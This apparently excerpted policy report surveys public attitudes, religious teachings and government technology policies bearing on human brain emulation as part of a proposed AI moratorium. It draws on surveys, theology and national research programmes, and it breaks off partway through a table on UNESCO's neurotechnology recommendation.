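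Many also worried that the upload would not be them. Readers of the story about the scientist have less reason to worry about this, because they are told plainly that he wakes up in the computer. His neurons are also replaced gradually while he is alive, whereas real mapping requires slicing up a dead brain, which might seem much more like dying. More people may therefore approve of the story than would approve of the real procedure.

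### A private afterlife or a public programme?

Participants in the website study ranked the most appealing features of uploading from a list of 13. Each first choice earned three points, each second choice two and each third choice one. Being there for loved ones after death scored highest with 165 points, followed by greater happiness with 98 and freedom from physical pain with 81.

The features most relevant to the plan of pausing AI scored much lower. Preserving brilliant minds got 59 points, helping humanity to survive got 48, and enhancing cognitive abilities got 32. People were thinking mostly about themselves and their families, which is unsurprising after watching two stories about individuals who die young. Nobody had suggested that uploaded researchers might be needed to make superintelligence safe. Someone who finds an endless digital life unappealing might accept uploading a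 few volunteers for that purpose, while someone who longs to see dead relatives again might object to governments creating a group of superhuman researchers.

The participants' fears would carry over more easily to a government programme, which would have to address them. Mental abuse or torture ranked first among their worries, with 95 points, and unequal access, hacking and ownership of one's mind also scored highly. Putting uploaded people to work on a problem the state considers urgent could make some of these worries worse, and it raises the question of what rights they would have to stop working or to be switched off.

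None of the studies by Laakasuo and colleagues can show how many people in a country approve of uploading, because they recruited whoever was willing. That is a reasonable way to look for links between traits, but a bad way to measure national opinion. The researchers note that their volunteers were probably more curious and open-minded than average. The links may also not hold in other countries. Concern for purity predicts disapproval among Finns and Americans, but a country with stricter ideas about purity wouldn't necessarily reject uploading, because people there may not see it as impure.

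### Brain implants, preserved brains and digital copies of the dead

For countries without any survey on uploading, opinion on related technologies offers a few hints.

In a 2020 poll by the state-run VTsIOM, 77% of Russians had a negative view of putting computer chips in people, according to Meduza's *Almost half of Russians say they fear forced ‘chip implantation’* (2020). Opposition was lower, at 64%, among people under 24. HSE University's *The Majority of Russians Do Not Support Microchip Implants* reports on a spring 2021 study in Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Croatia and Slovenia. Most Russians in that study would refuse a chip even for medical purposes, because they thought the risk of data leaks and misuse was too high.

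Russians seem less hostile when asked a broader question about health. VTsIOM surveyed 1,658 people in March 2025 about devices that connect the body to the internet, from wearable monitors to implants. Даудрих (2025), in *Интернет тел* ("The Internet of Bodies"), reports that 94% saw benefits and 92% saw harms, so most people saw both. The most common reason for not using such devices was good health.

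Refusing a chip implant is different from refusing to be uploaded. Almost half of the Russians who had heard of chip implants in 2020 feared getting one without their knowledge. That is a fear of being watched or controlled while alive, whereas uploading would happen at the end of life and raise the question of whether the person survives at all. But both involve distrust of whoever runs the machine, and in that respect the Russian results are a bad sign for uploading. A person with reason to fear what a company or government might do with a chip has more reason to fear what it might do with a copy of their whole mind.

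Americans have similar doubts about enhancement. Thornton and colleagues describe a 2016 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of people worried about brain chips that would improve healthy people's concentration and thinking, and would not want one. They also cite Sattler and Pietralla (2022), who found that people accept devices that restore normal abilities more readily than devices that go beyond them. Both results are relevant to the plan because it depends on enhancement. But the chips in the Pew survey were for ordinary consumers, and part of the worry was about inequality, which might matter less if only a small research team received the enhancement.

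Preserving a brain after death is closer to uploading, because a future emulation could start from a preserved brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation asked 298 people on Mechanical Turk about preservation and cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them) in *BPF's 2015 Attitudes About Brain Preservation Survey*. 29% could imagine signing up, although on average they gave the procedure only a 14% chance of working. Cost was the most common main objection, ahead of doubts about the science. The foundation campaigns for people to have this option, and people could see the subject in the survey's title before choosing to take part, so the sample probably leaned towards those who were already interested. The answers are some evidence of people's willingness to try preservation themselves, but not of their views on public policy.

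A "digital copy" of a dead person usually means a chatbot or avatar that software builds from their messages, recordings and photographs. Like the language model trained on a diary, it is a simulation, not an emulation. Someone might find such a copy of a parent comforting without thinking the parent had survived, or find it ghoulish and still want to be uploaded. *Should Death Do Us Part?* (Nairn and Bhargava, 2026) studied how audiences responded to a documentary about digital immortality, but a film's audience is not a national sample. There seem to be no national polls on digital copies that would allow comparison between countries.

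Chinese scholars have written about uploading, but their work doesn't show what the Chinese public thinks. Wang, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues that consciousness depends on physical processes in a particular body and that copying a structure cannot move it. If the upload is not conscious, Wang reasons, its survival is pointless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". Many of Thornton's participants similarly worried that the upload would not truly be them.

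### Where is there any evidence?

The table sorts countries by what researchers have asked there. It includes the countries whose governments a moratorium would most need. Surveys may exist even in countries marked "None known". The entries for Japan, South Korea and India are the least certain, because a survey published only in Japanese, Korean or Hindi would be easy to miss.

| Country | Surveys on uploading | Surveys on related technologies |
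|---|---|---|
| United States | Direct: average support for developing it is slightly below neutral in a quota sample of 1,015 | Wariness of brain chips for healthy people; some interest in brain preservation |
| Finland | Direct: 684 volunteers in three samples, useful for who approves but not for how many | None known |
| United Kingdom | Direct but very weak: just over a quarter of 82 mainly British people would upload | None known |
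| Russia | None known | Indirect: strong opposition to implanted chips, more mixed views of health devices |
| Poland, Ukraine, Croatia and Slovenia | None known | Indirect: a 2021 study of medical microchips |
| China | None known | None known |
| Japan, South Korea and India | None known | None known |
| Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | None known | None known |

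## How do the main religions judge mind uploading?

No major religion seems to have issued an official ruling on mind uploading. Catholic and evangelical authors have written the most that is relevant to it, and nearly all of their writing is hostile because they regard the body as part of the person. Hindu and Buddhist teachings are easier to reconcile with uploading, and Chinese traditions offer arguments for and against it. But a religion's teaching is a poor predictor of how its followers feel, and often a worse predictor of what their governments will allow.

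### The Catholic Church

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, teaches that spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, so the body is not just a container for the person. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome biological limits, and a footnote criticizes them for treating the body as an obstacle.

According to another footnote, even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". This is a rejection of functionalism, the view that a mind is whatever performs a mind's functions. The footnote is about AI, but it applies equally to uploading, since anyone who expects a computer model to have a mind because it does everything a brain does is relying on functionalism.

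The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, discusses transhumanism at length in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). Pope Leo XIV approved the text before its publication. It calls the transhumanist quest for immortality "naive and arrogant". In the passage closest to uploading, the commission worries that people may start to see self-awareness as information they could transfer to digital media "more resistant than human flesh".

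Some of the commission's objections are social. It fears a split between an enhanced humanity and an older one doomed to extinction, and complains that nobody has made clear who would have the power to decide. Anyone who proposes handing the problem of superintelligence to a small group of enhanced researchers would have to answer that complaint.

The International Theological Commission welcomes medical advances and treats the wish to surpass oneself as part of human nature, provided that the result does not replace the human. This position is compatible with brain emulation as medical research.

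Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, carries more authority than either of these texts. PBS NewsHour's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reports that he wants strong rules for AI, a milder demand than a halt, and wants developers to work for the common good instead of profit. According to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB), church leaders have been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade, and Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the encyclical's presentation in May.

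### American evangelicals

Evangelicals have no pope, so their official texts carry less weight. The most prominent come from the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Their ethics commission, the ERLC, released a statement of principles on AI in 2019 with more than 70 signatories. In 2023 delegates to the denomination's annual meeting adopted a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing AI, as Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports. The resolution declares that only God can create life.

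The Southern Baptist Convention's *On the Nature and Importance of the Physically Gathered Church* (2026) is about attending church in person and warns that technology may confuse "the goodness of embodied existence". A denomination that worries about watching services online is unlikely to welcome life without a body, though this is an inference.

Individual evangelicals have been more direct. Christ Over All's *Can I Upload My Consciousness into the Body of a Dog?* lists mind uploading among the "distorted aims" of transhumanism. It argues that God created people as individual bodies, male or female, and gave them tasks that need bodies, such as having children.

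A former head of the Southern Baptists' ethics commission says in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that the convention's resolutions do not bind anyone's conscience, though they are a serious sign of where the consensus lies.

### The argument from body and soul

Most Christian objections to uploading as a way to survive death come down to one argument:

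1. A human person is a union of body and soul.
2. A program running on a computer has neither that person's body nor that person's soul.
3. Therefore an upload is not the person whose brain it copies.

In Catholic teaching, the soul is what organizes matter into a living human body. This rules out the popular idea that a soul could move from its body into something else. On this view the soul is not information, so nobody could copy it from a brain scan.

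But Catholics also believe that the soul survives death and exists without a body until the resurrection. If the person survives too, then a person can exist without a body, and lacking one doesn't show that an upload isn't a person. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian on whom the Vatican note relies heavily, wrote that "my soul is not I", and Catholic philosophers still argue about whether he thought the whole person survives or only the soul. Engineers could also give an upload a robot body but not a soul, so the argument against uploading depends more on the soul than on the body.

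In 1950, the computing pioneer Alan Turing answered a related objection by arguing that if God gives souls to children, God could also give one to a machine. Building the machine, he reasoned, would no more usurp God's power than having children does. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine could never have a soul. But it doesn't show that a person could survive by uploading, because God would presumably give the upload a new soul, making it a new person with a dead person's memories.

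Christian transhumanists tend to reply that God made people to create and to heal, so using technology to defeat death continues work Christians already do. Mind Matters (2022), a website critical of transhumanism, describes the boldest version, in which evolving through technology is "the definitive Christian commitment". Its reviewer, J. R. Miller, objects that Christian transhumanists have no stable definition of a person and so cannot say who has human rights. This objection is stronger against endless self-modification than against uploading, because a faithful emulation is supposed to keep the person unchanged.

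A better reply challenges the first premise. John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest who was not a transhumanist, thought of the soul as a pattern of information that God will remember and embody again at the resurrection. If the soul is a pattern, an accurate emulation might preserve it. But two computers could run the same pattern at once, and the two uploads could not both be the one person who died.

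The theologian Victoria Lorrimar argues against uploading in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, drawing on research suggesting that thought depends on having a body, down to the metaphors people think in. An atheist could accept this argument because it does not require a soul. Engineers could respond by simulating a body along with the brain, as Eon Systems did for its fly, but nobody knows how detailed a simulated human body would have to be.

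The argument from body and soul, if sound, only rules out personal survival. An emulated scientist could still work on AI safety without being the scientist who died. People who believed that uploads had no souls might also find it easier to run them without rest, copy them and delete them. A Catholic would also ask how the researchers obtained the brain. The Church allows autopsies for scientific research, so it might tolerate mapping the brain of someone who had died naturally, but it would certainly condemn killing a volunteer to obtain a better-preserved brain.

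### Russian Orthodoxy and Islam

The Russian Orthodox Church teaches the unity of body and soul and expects the dead to rise bodily. In its main statement of social teaching, from 2000, the church condemns human cloning as an affront to human nature. Its leader, Patriarch Kirill, has criticized transhumanism in speeches.

Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity has a duty to use science to resurrect all of its ancestors. Russian transhumanists often claim him as a forerunner, but he wanted the dead restored to their bodies and would probably have considered a computer a poor substitute for a body.

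In Islam, God takes the soul at death and will raise the body on the last day. The Quran says that people have been given little knowledge of the spirit, which should make Muslims doubt any engineer's claim to have transferred one. They would most likely conclude that an upload is an imitation of someone whose soul is with God.

However, Sunni Islam has no central authority, and its jurists often judge new medical techniques by whether they are beneficial and needed. In 1986 an international academy of Islamic jurists accepted brain death as death, which shows that jurists can adapt old rules to new medicine. Muslims sympathetic to uploading could also cite the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal, who argued that people must earn immortality through their own efforts. But Iqbal meant spiritual effort, and he died in 1938, before electronic computers were developed.

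### Hinduism and Buddhism

*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the Hindu view that each person has an *atman*, or soul, that stays the same from one life to the next, while personality and even species may change. In this view, the atman is not physical but always lives in a physical body.

If the atman is the part of a person that lasts, a brain scan would miss it and copy only the parts that change. But Hindus expect the atman to move from one body to another, so a Hindu could reasonably ask whether a computer might serve as its next body. Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 11* quotes Donald Braxton's claim that digital immortality would turn the transmigration of souls into "a scientific fact". The comparison is loose, because in Hindu teaching a person's past actions determine the next life, and a technician could not redirect it. Many Hindus also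 hope to escape the cycle of rebirth, whereas an upload would stay in the world for as long as its computer kept running.

Buddhists deny that there is any lasting self. They see a person as a changing stream of mental and physical events, so strictly speaking nobody is the same person from one moment to the next. This makes the objection that an upload "wouldn't be me" much weaker. James Hughes, an American sociologist and former Buddhist monk, is among the transhumanists who see Buddhism as compatible with radical enhancement. On this view, a stream that continued on a computer might count as the person just as much as one that continued in a brain.

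In a 1987 discussion with scientists, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer, if the machine could support one.

A more traditional Buddhist might still object to the motive. Buddhists regard craving for continued existence as a cause of suffering, and paying to have one's brain copied looks like an extreme case of it. Uploading oneself to help others would be easier to defend, since many Buddhists admire those who return to the world for that purpose. But Garfield (2014), in *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, warns that Buddhists have defended an enormous variety of positions on almost every philosophical question.

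### Confucian and Daoist thought

The Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that people receive their body, hair and skin from their parents and must not damage them. Some Chinese people cite this line as a reason not to donate organs, and it would be an even stronger reason not to slice up a brain for uploading.

Other parts of Confucian thought are more favorable to uploading. Confucians understand people largely through their roles in a family and a society, so they may care less about whether an upload has the same soul than about whether it can still be a good mother or son. They also have strong duties to their ancestors. An uploaded grandfather could receive his family's respect in person, though his children might worry that they would never become heads of the family.

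Old Daoist texts can be read as supporting or opposing mind uploading. Daoists have sought long life and immortality for some two thousand years through diet, breathing exercises and alchemy, which might suggest sympathy for uploading. But most of these practices refine the body instead of abandoning it, and the *Zhuangzi*, one of the founding Daoist texts, advises people to accept death as one more natural change. The texts therefore can't make up for the lack of Chinese surveys.

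### Do believers feel what their religion teaches?

Nichols and colleagues tested whether Buddhists who deny a lasting self are less afraid of losing it. They surveyed Tibetan monks and nuns at two monastic settlements in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should.

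People rated how strongly they believed in a core self that never changes. They also ticked the thoughts that reassured them about death, including the thought that no self lasts anyway. They then imagined that they would die in a year and rated how much different aspects of death frightened them, including the destruction of the self. Both ratings in the table run from 1 to 7. The American figure for belief in a core self combines Christians and nonreligious people.

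| Group | Belief in a core self | Reassured by the no-self doctrine | Fear of the self's destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Hindus in India | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
| American Christians | 5.45 | 0% | 3.11 |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 | 9% | 3.33 |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 |

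The monks and nuns denied the self most firmly and were by far the most afraid of its destruction. Lay Tibetans, who share their religion, had the lowest average fear of any real group, although the differences among the non-monastic groups were too small to be reliable.

When the researchers combined all the fears on the scale, including punishment after death and harm to one's family, the Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns scored about the same as most other groups. People sometimes summarize the study too broadly, as showing that Tibetan Buddhists fear death more than others do, and the paper's abstract describes the monks and nuns in much the same way.

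The monks and nuns were also less willing to give up some of their own life for a stranger. In another task, people imagined having a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months to live. 72% of the monks and nuns said they would keep it even if it would give a stranger more than five extra years, compared with between 26% and 34% of the Hindus and Americans.

Nichols and colleagues suspect that memory preserves people's sense of self whatever they believe. A monk who remembers his childhood still feels that it happened to him. If his training has convinced him only that this self won't continue into the next life, death may seem more final to him than to a Christian. None of the monks and nuns were long-term meditators, who might have answered differently.

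Some of their answers may have repeated what they had been taught rather than what they personally felt. When the researchers asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar they would be to their present selves in five years, every one of them answered zero.

The study did not cover uploading, and its results could support opposite predictions. Monks and nuns who accept the doctrine should see little point in preserving themselves on a computer, but people this afraid of losing the self might want very much to preserve it.

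American Christians don't seem to follow their official teaching closely either. Their beliefs about a lasting self were indistinguishable from those of nonreligious Americans. Nichols and colleagues also describe the usual Christian belief as a soul that can live without a body, which is close to the view the Vatican note rejects. If many Christians do think the soul is separable, the argument about body and soul can't be their main reason for disliking uploading.

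Religious Americans approved of uploading less than other Americans did, though the evidence from Finland was weaker. An experiment by Vail and colleagues (2020), cited in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, fits the idea that believers need uploading less. The prospect of extending life through technology reduced atheists' fear of death, but the idea of a soul living on did not. Religion may therefore predict attitudes to uploading mainly through what people hope for after death, much less through official teaching about the body.

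### Does religion decide what governments allow?

A religion may have clear teachings, many followers or influence over a government, but often not all three. The Catholic Church has the most developed position on transhumanism, but few followers in China or Russia. About four-fifths of Indians are Hindu, but nobody can issue a ruling on behalf of Hinduism. Evangelicals are only about a quarter of American adults, but Republican politicians depend on their votes.

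Religious voters can influence research policy, as they did with stem cells in the United States. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which many evangelicals and Catholics opposed because it destroys embryos. Companies and state governments continued to pay for the research, and President Barack Obama lifted the restrictions in 2009. Similar pressure could hinder human emulation more, because it is so expensive that it might depend on public money.

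Religious influence has also complicated an international agreement. Almost every government opposed cloning human babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban it. But the Vatican, the United States and Costa Rica wanted to ban cloning embryos for research as well, while Britain, China and others wanted to allow it. The treaty failed, and in 2005 the UN instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with China, India and Britain voting against. Negotiators who added emulation to an AI moratorium would risk a similar dispute over what research to permit. They could also lose religious allies, since some faith leaders signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

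A secular government may restrict a technology for non-religious reasons, such as safety, equality or political control. China's ruling party is officially atheist, but a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for creating gene-edited babies. France keeps religion out of government more strictly than most countries, but it bans surrogacy and home DNA tests.

Religious governments can also be permissive. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, approved research on embryonic stem cells in 2002, while Bush was restricting it in the United States. Clerics can find reasons to permit a technology that promises cures or national prestige, and in some countries they have good reason to do so. The Saudi king appoints his kingdom's most senior clerics, so they would probably not oppose him if he wanted to fund brain emulation. The Russian Orthodox Church is formally more independent, but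 it relies heavily on the Kremlin's support and would find it hard to block a project that the president favoured.

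## Which states' technology policies favour or resist brain emulation?

No government seems to have adopted a policy for or against mind uploading. Japan has an official goal that sounds close to it, while prominent figures in Russia have attacked the ideas behind it. The United States, China and the European Union fund brain research that could make emulation easier, but mainly for the sake of medicine, industry and better AI.

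Nobody has surveyed officials about uploading, so the best evidence is what governments fund, plan and forbid. But a policy that advances emulation may not reflect support for uploading. A health ministry that funds brain maps to fight Alzheimer's disease brings emulation closer even if its officials find the idea of an uploaded person absurd.

### The United States

America's main public programme is the BRAIN Initiative, which the National Institutes of Health runs. Its ten-year roadmap, *Inventing the Future* (2025), has four priorities: linking up the initiative's databases, treating disease by adjusting particular brain circuits, studying the human brain more directly, and exchanging ideas between neuroscience and AI. The main justification is that a third of Americans live with a chronic brain disorder. The roadmap never mentions emulation or uploading.

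Some of the work would help emulation anyway. The linked databases will include maps of how neurons connect in several species, and in 2023 NIH awarded about $150 million over five years to groups developing ways to map whole mammalian brains.

Emulation does not seem to have been a popular idea among the scientists NIH consulted. According to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, the initiative's director, John Ngai, asked about 100 researchers who work with it to "dream big" about the coming decade. They could reasonably have hoped for a serious attempt to emulate a mouse brain in that time, though not for a human emulation. Either few of them suggested such an attempt or officials left it out.

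Of the priorities for brain research, improving AI may help emulation the least, because officials who value brain research for that purpose have little reason to want emulation as a substitute for AI. NIH hopes that insights from biology will make AI more like a brain, which runs on only 15 to 20 watts. MIRI's draft treaty would outlaw research into better general AI methods, so it might stop some of this work.

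The initiative's budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in fiscal year 2025, though congressional appropriators later proposed adding $108 million for 2026. The Trump administration also removed one of the initiative's two co-directors. Researchers told The Transmitter about cancelled grants and hiring freezes across neuroscience, so the cuts do not show hostility to emulation in particular. But the government is far from paying for emulation. At its 2025 budget, the initiative would need more than 300 years to spend the $100 billion that a human wiring map would cost with current equipment.

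Most American work aimed openly at emulation depends on private money. Examples include Eon Systems, the company with the simulated fly, and the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud* (Hughes and Eisikovits) lists among the groups developing whole brain emulation. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that scientists now expect human emulation to happen eventually, though it is probably a few decades away. The institute hopes for virtual experiments on brain diseases, faster drug testing and more efficient AI, but does not list living on after death as a benefit.

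No federal law forbids emulating a person, but two states have passed laws that could affect uploads. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred AI from legal personhood. Utah's legislators ruled out personhood for plants, lakes and astronomical objects at the same time, so they were probably not thinking about uploaded humans. If a court still classed an upload as AI, the upload could not own property or sue anyone who mistreated it.

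### Investors and populists

Some of America's best-known technology leaders are interested in uploading. In 2018 Sam Altman joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that wanted to preserve brains for later uploading. Elon Musk suggested in 2020 that people with Neuralink's brain implants might one day store their memories and load them into a new body. Both men also run companies that build advanced AI, and they have not delayed that work to wait for uploading, although both supported a slowdown in September 2026.

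The investor Marc Andreessen is more hostile to delaying AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that these deaths are a form of murder. Someone with that view might welcome emulation as a product but would reject a plan that starts by stopping AI.

Populists on the right also object to the transhumanist goal itself. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* has had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, whose 2023 book *Dark Aeon* describes transhumanism as a war against humanity. Bannon signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so he would welcome a halt to its development, but an uploaded elite is close to what he fears.

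On the left, Bernie Sanders seems to have said nothing about uploading. He usually complains that billionaires control technology and keep the benefits, and he could easily say the same of a privately funded digital afterlife. A public programme restricted to medical research would offend fewer people. Both populists and investors have influence in the Republican Party, so the current administration's view of emulation might depend on which group lobbied the president first.

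### China's plans for brains and machines

The Chinese government has made brain technology an economic priority. Euclera's English translation of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists brain–computer interfaces among the "industries of the future", alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G. The government promises to increase funding for these industries and to share their risks. Dawn's *Expert hopes China will embrace brain-computer tech in 3-5 years* (2026) quotes the scientist Yao Dezhong, who expects the interfaces to reach practical public use within three to five years.

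A brain–computer interface connects a living brain to a machine, for example so that a paralysed person can move a cursor. Better electrodes would improve the recordings that emulation needs, but today's implants record from only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, and the patient stays in the same body. A Chinese official could enthusiastically support brain–computer interfaces without having considered uploading.

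China's government also intends to regulate these industries as they grow. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang points out that the plan's chapter on them calls for "sandbox" rules, which let companies try out products under supervision. If brain emulation ever looked like a promising industry, the government could use such rules to permit it on a small scale.

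China's national brain project, which began in 2021, aims to understand cognition, treat brain disease and develop brain-inspired computing. In 2025, engineers at Zhejiang University built Darwin Monkey, a brain-inspired computer with about 2 billion artificial neurons. Such machines are based on general principles from biology and do not reproduce any particular animal's brain. They are a form of AI, so a moratorium on AI might restrict them.

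Chinese planners value AI more than brain emulation. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the same five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The government's optimism about technology is therefore weak evidence that it would favour emulation under an AI halt, because it would first have to restrict a technology it values more.

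### Chinese rules on digital people

Chinese regulators have written unusually detailed rules about software that imitates people. In September 2026, the country's top court issued guidelines that prohibit creating or distributing a recognizable digital replica of another person without their consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

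Chinese regulators published draft rules on "digital virtual humans" in April. According to Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, the rules would forbid modelling a specific person from their face, voice or other information without their consent, and would make whoever actually operates the figure responsible for what it does. The second rule works for a virtual news presenter but would be harder to apply to an upload, which is supposed to make its own decisions.

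Under China's civil code, close relatives can sue over the misuse of a dead person's name or likeness. China's rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, may also affect digital copies of the dead. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), they apply to services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide lasting emotional interaction. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) also reports a ban on virtual relatives for minors, which would presumably cover a chatbot made to resemble a dead parent.

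These rules do not amount to opposition to uploading. Volunteers could consent before they died, and the companion rules exempt scientific research that involves no lasting emotional interaction. The labelling requirement would be harder to reconcile with uploading, because providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI service and not a natural person. If regulators applied this to emulations, a family talking to their uploaded grandfather would have to be told that he was not a natural person.

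### Japan's goal for 2050

In 2020 the Japanese government adopted a set of long-range research targets called the Moonshot programme. Its first goal, which could sound transhumanist out of context, is a society in which people are free from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050.

The detailed targets are more practical. Most concern "cybernetic avatars", which are robots and on-screen figures that a living person controls from a distance. By 2030, for example, one person should be able to operate ten or more avatars on a single task as quickly and accurately as they could operate one avatar. The government presents this partly as a response to Japan's ageing and shrinking population, since a person who cannot leave home could still work through an avatar.

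Another Japanese target is that by 2050, anyone who wants to should be able to raise their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities to the highest level. This is much closer to the plan of pausing AI to make people smarter, but it does not specify uploading as the method, and it is meant for everyone who wants enhancement, whereas the plan needs only a small group of researchers. Among the governments a moratorium would most need, Japan's seems to be the only one with an official goal of enhancing the minds of healthy people.

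Uploading doesn't seem to be a forbidden subject in Japanese science. Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has openly worked towards it for years and helped to found a company for the purpose. But his freedom to pursue uploading doesn't make it government policy. The government wants better AI as well as better humans, and another of its Moonshot goals is to develop AI robots that learn and act by themselves.

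### Europe after the Human Brain Project

The European Union once came closer to backing emulation than any other major power. Its Human Brain Project began in 2013, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram championed its aim of simulating a whole human brain within about ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticizing the project's narrow focus and its management. The organizers changed its leadership and turned it towards shared data, computing and medical tools. The project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, and its successor, EBRAINS, provides such tools to researchers. Hughes and Eisikovits note that Markram's separate Swiss project, Blue Brain, finished in 2024.

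The critics mainly objected that the goal was premature and the project badly run. They did not argue that a digital brain would be unethical, so a future emulation programme might meet little moral resistance from European scientists. Its supporters would still have to explain to officials why it would go better than the last project.

European researchers still build models of individual people's brains. *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain*, an article in the European Commission's Horizon Magazine, describes the work of Viktor Jirsa in Marseille, who wants surgeons to be able to test an operation on a virtual copy of a patient's brain. Jirsa's models represent the activity of brain regions and do not include every neuron, so they are simulations in the sense used here. They might make the public more comfortable with the phrase "a copy of your brain", but patients who agree to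 one are hoping for a better operation, not for their minds to be uploaded.

The most recent European advice concerns living users of systems that combine AI with neurotechnology. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, published it as a statement on 8 September 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an approach, because political, economic and moral choices are built into the systems' devices, models, cloud services and business practices. The group compares the potential of these systems to that of large language models.

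It defines neuro-AI as systems that monitor, interpret or interact with neural activity. Recording a volunteer's brain for an emulation would fit that definition, but the finished emulation of a dead person fits less well because no biological brain is left to monitor. The group wants rules to take account of "plausible future developments", which would give regulators a reason to consider emulation once it looked feasible. Its point about the choices built into infrastructure would apply even more strongly to uploaded people, who would depend on computers to exist.

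### Russia's private enthusiasts and official critics

Russia has produced one of the world's most ambitious uploading projects, but with private money. The businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 and set out four stages:

1. By 2020, a robot body that a person controls through a brain–computer interface.
2. By 2025, a robot body that can house a transplanted human brain.
3. By 2035, an artificial brain that can receive a person's personality.
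4. By 2045, a body made of something like a hologram.

The 2025 deadline passed without a brain transplant. The Russian Transhumanist Movement claims more than 5,000 members on its website, where it lists projects on cryonics, raising intelligence and "digital immortality". That is a tiny following in a country of more than 140 million, and neither group speaks for the government.

Influential Russians have been hostile to transhumanist ideas. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a leading state research centre, warned the upper house of parliament in 2015 that science could let an elite create a subspecies of obedient "servant" humans. His objection was largely political, since he presented the danger as coming from the West. His institute combines biology, computing and cognitive science, so he evidently doesn't object to the research when Russians control it. Patriarch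 Kirill has also criticized transhumanism.

President Vladimir Putin seems less opposed to the wish to extend life. In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing caught him telling Xi Jinping, through an interpreter, that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even reach immortality. Xi replied that some people expect humans to live to 150 this century. Both men were talking about keeping a body alive, and they were chatting casually rather than stating policy. Still, the exchange suggests that Russian officials might drop their criticism of transhumanism if a Russian technology promised the country's leaders longer lives.

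### India and the Gulf states

There is little evidence of whether Indian officials would favour or resist brain emulation. In 2024 a government-supported brain centre at the technology institute IIT Madras published detailed three-dimensional images of fetal brains. The images show cells but not the wiring an emulation would need, and the centre intends them for medicine and basic science. The Indian cabinet approved more than $1 billion for AI the same year, but that doesn't show what officials would think of uploading either.

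Gulf governments have supported several technologies related to brain emulation. Saudi Arabia's Hevolution Foundation has promised up to $1 billion a year for research on ageing, and the investment fund of Neom, the kingdom's planned city, backed the American brain-implant company Paradromics in 2025. In the United Arab Emirates, Neuralink set up a trial of its implant with an Abu Dhabi hospital. Rulers who want longer lives and a share of new industries might well pay for emulation if it worked. But both countries are spending far more on AI data centres, and an emulation programme tied to a halt in AI development would put those investments at risk.

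### Does UNESCO's recommendation cover emulation?

In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the closest thing to a worldwide norm. UNESCO's 194 member states negotiated the text word by word, according to a guide from three of its national commissions. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes the recommendation as non-binding guidance that governments can base their own policies on.

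The guide defines neurotechnology as any device, system or procedure that interacts with the human nervous system, from a headband that measures attention to an electrode deep in the brain. Neural data means information about the nervous system's structure, activity or function, which would almost certainly include a connectome, since it describes a brain's structure. But the guide does not mention emulation, and the recommendation's provisions fit some steps of emulation much better than others.

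| Step | Relevant provision | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a living volunteer's brain | Use must be voluntary and informed | Yes |
| Storing a map of the brain after death | Safeguards for neural data | Probably, though the rules mostly concern living users |
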